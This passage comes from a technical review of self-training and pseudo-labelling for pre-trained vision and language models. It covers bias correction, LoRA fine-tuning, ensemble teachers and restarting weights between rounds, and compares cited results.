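With very few labels, better selection of pseudo-labels may not be enough. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) used training logs to find out why FreeMatch and CoMatch failed on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels. The networks memorised the labelled images, and confident but wrong pseudo-labels then dominated training. FreeMatch finished at 9.8% accuracy. CoMatch accepted almost no pseudo-labels after the start but still reached 30.7%, because it also compares images with each other using a loss that has no confidence threshold.

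### Using true labels to cancel the bias

Another approach measures the pseudo-labels' errors on labelled images and subtracts their effect. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) introduced this for training, with a loss that keeps the true solution as a local minimum, which ordinary self-training doesn't guarantee. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, apply it to each gradient:

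$$g = g_{\text{true}} + \lambda\,\big(g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{unlabelled}} - g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

The first term uses the true labels. The other two use a teacher's labels, one on the unlabelled images and the other on the labelled images. If both sets of images come from the same distribution, the teacher's mistakes have the same average effect in these two terms and cancel out. The gradient is then right on average for any $\lambda$, however bad the teacher is.

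The correction adds noise, especially when there are few labelled images. In the two-class example, the first classifier labelled 25% of the images as B when the true share was 50%. It would make the same 25-point error on average on randomly chosen labelled images, so the corrected estimate would be 50% on average. But the standard error of that estimate is about 19 points with eight labelled images, compared with 5 points with 100.

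Shoham and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ to keep the noise low. Their bound on the variance is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{1+r}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $r$ is the ratio of labelled to unlabelled images in a batch, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from true labels, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the difference that the teacher's errors make. With FixMatch's batches, $r$ is 1/7. If the two variances are equal, $\lambda^*$ is 0.44, and if the teacher's errors contribute nine times as much, it drops to 0.09. Neither variance is known in practice, so the method adjusts $\lambda$ after every step to make the combined gradient shorter.

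In one experiment, a ResNet-50 learned to estimate people's ages from about 700 labelled faces and 16,500 unlabelled ones. When the teacher's training data included few people under 30, ordinary training on the teacher's labels did worse than training on the true labels alone, and the corrected method did better than both. On CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier on fixed pre-trained features, the correction helped most on three classes of distorted images that the teacher classified poorly.

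These experiments used a fixed teacher, so they don't test whether the correction stops a feedback loop. Shoham and colleagues say the loss also stays unbiased when the model relabels its own data, but that requires labelled images the teacher wasn't trained on. Once a network has memorised its labelled images, its pseudo-labels for them match the true labels, and $g_{\text{pseudo}}^{\text{labelled}}$ equals $g_{\text{true}}$. With $\lambda = 1$ the two cancel, leaving only the uncorrected pseudo-labels. Keeping some labelled images out of the teacher's training would avoid this, but with four per class, holding back one from each class removes a quarter of the true labels from that training.

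## How much of a pre-trained model should be retrained, and should each round start afresh?

Besides improving the pseudo-labels, researchers can protect a pre-trained network by letting the labels change only a small part of it, or by discarding the changes after each round and starting again.

How much semi-supervised learning helps depends on the starting point. In *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification*, semi-supervised methods substantially improved networks trained from scratch to recognise birds and fungi, but ordinary fine-tuning of a pre-trained network did far better. The methods also improved pre-trained networks, but unlabelled images of unfamiliar species, which had helped when training from scratch, often made these networks less accurate. The most robust approach was to fine-tune on the true labels first and then train on the resulting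 model's predictions.

### Where the gains shrink

In *Self-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned EfficientNet-B2, a compact image network pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100. With 400 true labels, FixMatch was 2.9 points more accurate than fine-tuning on those labels alone, but it added almost nothing with 10,000. In *Progressive Feature Adjustment for Semi-supervised Learning from Pretrained Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeated the FixMatch runs, altering the labelled images more heavily, and got larger gains. The table gives accuracies in per cent and also includes their own method and their runs with a randomly initialised Wide ResNet.

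| Starting weights and method | 400 labels | 2,500 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, labels only | 39.2 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| Pre-trained, FixMatch, first version | 42.1 | 70.0 | 78.3 |
| Pre-trained, FixMatch, heavier alterations | 47.1 | 74.4 | 81.6 |
| Pre-trained, Progressive Feature Adjustment | 54.5 | 76.9 | 83.1 |
| Random, FixMatch | 57.5 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Random, Progressive Feature Adjustment | 57.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |

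The labels-only scores are the same in both papers, so part of the larger gain may come from altering the labelled images rather than from the pseudo-labels. The gains don't always shrink, either. On Aircraft with 15% of the images labelled, where training on labels alone left much more room for improvement, FixMatch raised the accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-50 from 39.6% to 60.2%.

### Bias inherited from pre-training

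Xu and colleagues argue that features learned from ImageNet can lead a new classifier to rely on misleading clues, such as the background of a photograph. Its pseudo-labels then reinforce that reliance. A network that starts from random weights also produces wrong pseudo-labels, but it inherits no bias from pre-training.

To test this, Xu and colleagues tracked the labels FixMatch gave to images in Aircraft. Images that first received the right label mostly kept it. Among images that first received a wrong label, the share that FixMatch later corrected soon stopped rising. They compared these results with their own method but not with FixMatch trained from scratch, so the curves show that mistakes persisted but not that pre-training was the reason.

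Progressive Feature Adjustment trains the classifier on true labels only, as DST does with its main head. Instead of adding a second head, this method keeps a running mean $\mu_c$ of the features of each class. It then pulls each image towards the mean of its own class and away from the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_f(x,y) = -\ln\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\mu_y, f(x))/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(\mu_j, f(x))/T\big)}$$

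Here $f(x)$ are the features of a heavily altered image and $y$ is its true label or accepted pseudo-label. The cosine measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction, and $T = 0.1$ magnifies small differences. With two classes, an image with a cosine of 0.6 to its own class mean and 0.5 to the other has a loss of 0.31. If the first cosine rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.05.

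A wrong pseudo-label still shifts the features and the class mean. But the classifier keeps learning from correct labels, so it can learn to ignore some of these shifts.

With 400 labels, the method improved on FixMatch by 7.4 points when training started from pre-trained weights, but did not improve on it when training started from random weights. This fits the inherited-bias explanation, although the two starting points used different networks. DST, which has a similar design, did improve on FixMatch when trained from scratch. But Xu and colleagues' FixMatch baseline was already about seven points more accurate than DST's, which may have left less room for improvement.

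### Training a small part of the network

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. A common version, LoRA, adds a correction to selected layers. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, LoRA changes the output to

$$h = Wx + \alpha BAx$$

where $W$ stays frozen, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, and $A$ and $B$ are trainable matrices. The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W$ has 589,824 weights. With $r = 4$, $A$ and $B$ have 6,144 between them, or about 1% as many.

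AdaptFormer, another version, inserts small trainable modules into a vision transformer. Prompt tuning adds trainable vectors to the image patches that each layer processes. In all three, removing the additions restores the original network exactly, so training can't permanently erase the pre-trained features.

The network can still behave badly while the additions are in place. LoRA limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not the size of the change. Deployed classifiers have collapsed after updating less than 1% of their weights, so training only a small share of the weights does not guarantee stability.

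### Labels alone against semi-supervised methods

Standard image datasets have become a weak test of self-training from large pre-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a linear head on frozen features already reached 85.0% accuracy with CLIP and 91.7% with DINOv2. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) therefore chose six tasks on which frozen features do less well: recognising textures, scenes, satellite images and eye disease, counting objects, and judging distance from a vehicle. They used two amounts of labelled data for each task, giving 12 settings.

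They also did not use extra labelled images to choose settings, which can make a method look better than it would in practice. Instead, they computed seven scores for each candidate from its features and predictions on unlabelled images, ranked the candidates on each score, and chose the one with the best average rank. On average, the chosen candidate's accuracy was 2.6 points below the best available, compared with 8.9 for a random choice.

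The table gives average accuracies over the 12 settings. SoftMatch weights pseudo-labels by confidence instead of using a fixed cut-off. FineSSL is designed for large pre-trained networks. The last two rows are Zhang and colleagues' single-round versions of self-training.

| Training method | CLIP, all weights | CLIP, LoRA | DINOv2, all weights | DINOv2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 47.4 | 55.7 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
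| FixMatch | 43.7 | 53.7 | 38.3 | 47.6 |
| FlexMatch | 45.2 | 56.2 | 37.5 | 48.6 |
| SoftMatch | 46.3 | 59.7 | 40.1 | 50.2 |
| FineSSL | 19.5 | 53.9 | 23.9 | 49.8 |
| Pseudo-labels from one model | 48.0 | 54.7 | 44.6 | 52.9 |
| Pseudo-labels from four models | 60.8 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 61.2 |

LoRA improved labels-only training and all four existing semi-supervised methods. Including AdaptFormer, there were 24 comparisons between those four methods and labels-only training, and labels-only training had the higher average in 21. The three exceptions all used CLIP with LoRA or AdaptFormer.

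Results vary much more between tasks than the averages show. Using DINOv2 with LoRA, FineSSL raised accuracy on satellite images from 63.1% to 87.4% with two labels per class, but lowered it on object counting from 61.7% to 31.7% with 20 labels per class. The labels-only models were almost equally accurate on the two tasks, so their accuracy doesn't by itself predict whether pseudo-labels will help. The task alone doesn't predict it either, since FlexMatch reached 66.9% on the same counting task.

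### Several models as the teacher

Zhang and colleagues obtained better pseudo-labels by combining models that tend to make different mistakes. They fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 on the labelled images, each once with LoRA and once with AdaptFormer. The four resulting models then voted on every unlabelled image:

$$\bar{e}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} e_{i,k}$$

Here $e_{i,k}$ is a list with a 1 for the class that model $k$ predicts and a 0 for every other class. If three models predict "river" and one predicts "lake", the pseudo-label is 75% river and 25% lake. Averaging the models' predicted probabilities worked less well, because some models are more confident than others and the most confident can dominate the average.

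A fresh copy of a pre-trained network then trains on these fixed labels. There is only one round and no confidence threshold, so the student never changes its own labels.

When four models supplied the pseudo-labels, training all of CLIP's weights worked about as well as LoRA (60.8% and 60.5%), but the gap was nearly seven points when only one model supplied them. This is good evidence that the quality of the pseudo-labels can matter more than how much of the network is trained.

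The ensemble did not always improve results. On the distance task with ten labels per class, DINOv2 with LoRA scored 71.7% when trained on the labels alone, 77.8% with its own pseudo-labels, and 63.7% with the ensemble's. In a separate test with up to six sources of labels, each additional source helped less, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using two to four.

### Wrong labels can still mislead a frozen network

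Gan and Wei (2024), in *Erasing the Bias*, introduced FineSSL, which keeps CLIP frozen and uses prompt tuning. For each number of labels they tested with FixMatch on CIFAR-100, prompt tuning beat both training all the weights and training only the head.

Some self-training methods still reduced accuracy when CLIP was frozen. With one label per class on CIFAR-10, training on the labels alone gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for FixMatch and 48.5% for Lee's pseudo-labelling. With four labels per class, labels alone gave 86.9%, while FixMatch reached 97.4% and Lee's pseudo-labelling 92.8%. The frozen weights were the same in both cases, so the harm depended on how well the trainable part could learn from a few labels.

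Gan and Wei blame CLIP's existing bias towards some classes, which self-training strengthens. They also blame its overconfidence, because labels it predicts with high probability are often wrong.

FineSSL addresses the first problem by making the loss stricter for classes that the network rarely predicts with confidence:

$$\mathcal{H}_m(y,z) = -\ln\frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y}+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{z_k+\alpha_t\Delta_y}}, \qquad \Delta_y = 1-\frac{\sigma(y)}{\max_k\sigma(k)}$$

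Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, $\sigma(k)$ is the number of confident predictions of that class, and $\alpha_t$ grows with the imbalance between classes. With two classes, a score of 2 for the labelled class and 0 for the other gives an ordinary loss of 0.13. An extra margin $\alpha_t\Delta_y$ of 2 raises the loss to 0.69, so the network keeps learning the weak class.

For the second problem, FineSSL trains a separate classifier on softened labels and uses its confidence to weight each pseudo-label. The gradients from this classifier don't reach the rest of the network.

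With four labels per class on CIFAR-100, FineSSL scored 80.4%. Without the margins it scored 76.7%, slightly below FixMatch's 77.1%, while removing the separate classifier lowered its score by only 0.2 points. Removing the classifier had a larger effect on bird photographs when the unlabelled set included unfamiliar species, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.6%.

Liu and colleagues' triple-expert method, which sends pseudo-labels of high, medium and low confidence to separate LoRA modules, made a smaller difference. On Food-101 with two labels per class, one module scored 87.3%, and a larger one with as many trainable weights as the three experts scored 87.7%. The three experts scored 88.4%, but only 87.5% when the method assigned images to them at random. Sorting by confidence helped a little, but the single module already performed well.

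### A low final score doesn't prove collapse

These experiments are better evidence about final accuracy than about collapse. Zhang and colleagues report no training curves, so a low score could come from a network that lost its accuracy or from one that never learned the task.

With all weights trainable, FineSSL scored 1.5% starting from CLIP and 2.8% starting from DINOv2 on scenes with three labels per class, close to the 0.25% expected from guessing among 397 classes. Near-total failures like these, which look like a collapse, can happen without pseudo-labels. Training all of DINOv2's weights on true labels alone gave only 5.2% on satellite images with one label per class.

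Another experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to measuring a loss during self-training. They first fine-tuned DINOv2 on the labelled images with LoRA, then continued with SoftMatch.

| Task | After training on labels only | SoftMatch from the original weights | SoftMatch from the labels-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 68.4% | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| Eye disease | 44.9% | 44.5% | 43.9% |
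| Distance | 54.0% | 27.9% | 50.1% |

In the last column, the network ended below the accuracy it had when SoftMatch began. Without an accuracy curve, we can't tell whether it was still declining or was recovering from a larger drop. Fitting the labelled images first avoided most of the accuracy loss on the distance task but made the other two results slightly worse, so it is an unreliable safeguard.

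### What the next round keeps

When self-training works in rounds, the labels and the weights can carry errors forward separately. Let $\theta_r$ be the weights at the end of round $r$ and $\hat{y}(\theta_r)$ the pseudo-labels they produce. The next round computes

$$\theta_{r+1} = \text{Train}\big(\theta_{\text{start}},\; D_L,\; \hat{y}(\theta_r)\big)$$

where $D_L$ is the set of images or texts with true labels. The starting weights $\theta_{\text{start}}$ can be the current weights, the original pre-trained weights or new random ones. The pseudo-labels come from the previous model in all three cases.

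| Start of the next round | Errors stored in the weights | Pre-trained features | Errors in the pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | Kept | Kept as far as earlier rounds left them intact | Kept |
| Original pre-trained weights | Removed | Restored | Kept |
| Random weights | Removed | Lost, except for what the pseudo-labels pass on | Kept |

This differs from resetting a deployed classifier. The original network then produces the next labels, so the reset discards the collapsed network's labels as well as its weights.

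Continuing from the current weights saves training time, but the model may have little left to learn from its own labels. *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) examined this in a network that labels every pixel of an image. When the latest model supplied new labels and nothing else changed, the training loss was very low from the start. A model that accepts only labels with at least 0.95 confidence, for example, has a loss of at most $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ on the same images, whether or not the labels are right. Accepting a larger share of labels raised the loss only a little, but altering the images more heavily made them difficult enough for the model to learn from again.

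### Restarting from random or pre-trained weights

The classical algorithm trains a new classifier in every round, as *Self-Training* describes. *A Comparative Study of Pre-training and Self-training* did the same with BERT, following a method called Curriculum Labeling. Restarting was meant to stop earlier wrong predictions from accumulating in the weights. Each round relabelled the unlabelled texts and accepted a larger share of them, starting with the most confident predictions.

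Restarting from random weights lost most of the benefit of pre-training. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuned BERT scored 77.0%. When it served as the first teacher and every student started from random weights, the last student scored 53.4%, close to the 52.7% scored by a randomly initialised network trained only on the true labels. On film reviews the drop was smaller, from 88.8% to 85.5%.

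Self-training beat ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets tested when each student started from the pre-trained weights. The comparative study concludes that self-training adds nothing to pre-training and fine-tuning, but its students started from random weights. For a pre-trained model, this is a fairly strong reason to restart from the pre-trained weights if the method restarts at all.

Restarting from the original weights doesn't correct the pseudo-labels. Zhang and colleagues also restarted each student from those weights. When one model supplied the labels, average accuracy fell by 1.0 point for CLIP with LoRA and by 3.2 for DINOv2 with LoRA, but rose by about a point with AdaptFormer and with full training. Labels from four models raised accuracy in all six cases, by 5 to 17 points, although the students restarted in the same way.

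In one case in the comparative study, self-training sharply reduced accuracy even though every round restarted from random weights. The task was to classify news into four topics, one of which had seven times as many labelled examples as each of the others. Training from random weights on the true labels alone gave 74.2% accuracy, while self-training gave 44.9%. When the first teacher was pre-trained and fine-tuned, the students still reached only 56.3%. With balanced classes, both versions of self-training had scored 88.0%. The confident pseudo-labels probably favoured the common topic, so each new network learned the same bias from its training data.

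The imbalance in the earlier two-class example grew in the same way, even though every round trained a new classifier. If the labels repeat a mistake consistently, a new network tends to learn it too.

A method can also carry its rules for selecting labels from one round to the next. *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022), which trains networks to locate points such as joints in images, reinitialises the network every round but searches for new confidence thresholds near those of the previous round. Searching near the old thresholds made training converge faster and slightly improved the results, but a badly chosen threshold can influence later rounds even though the weights are reset.
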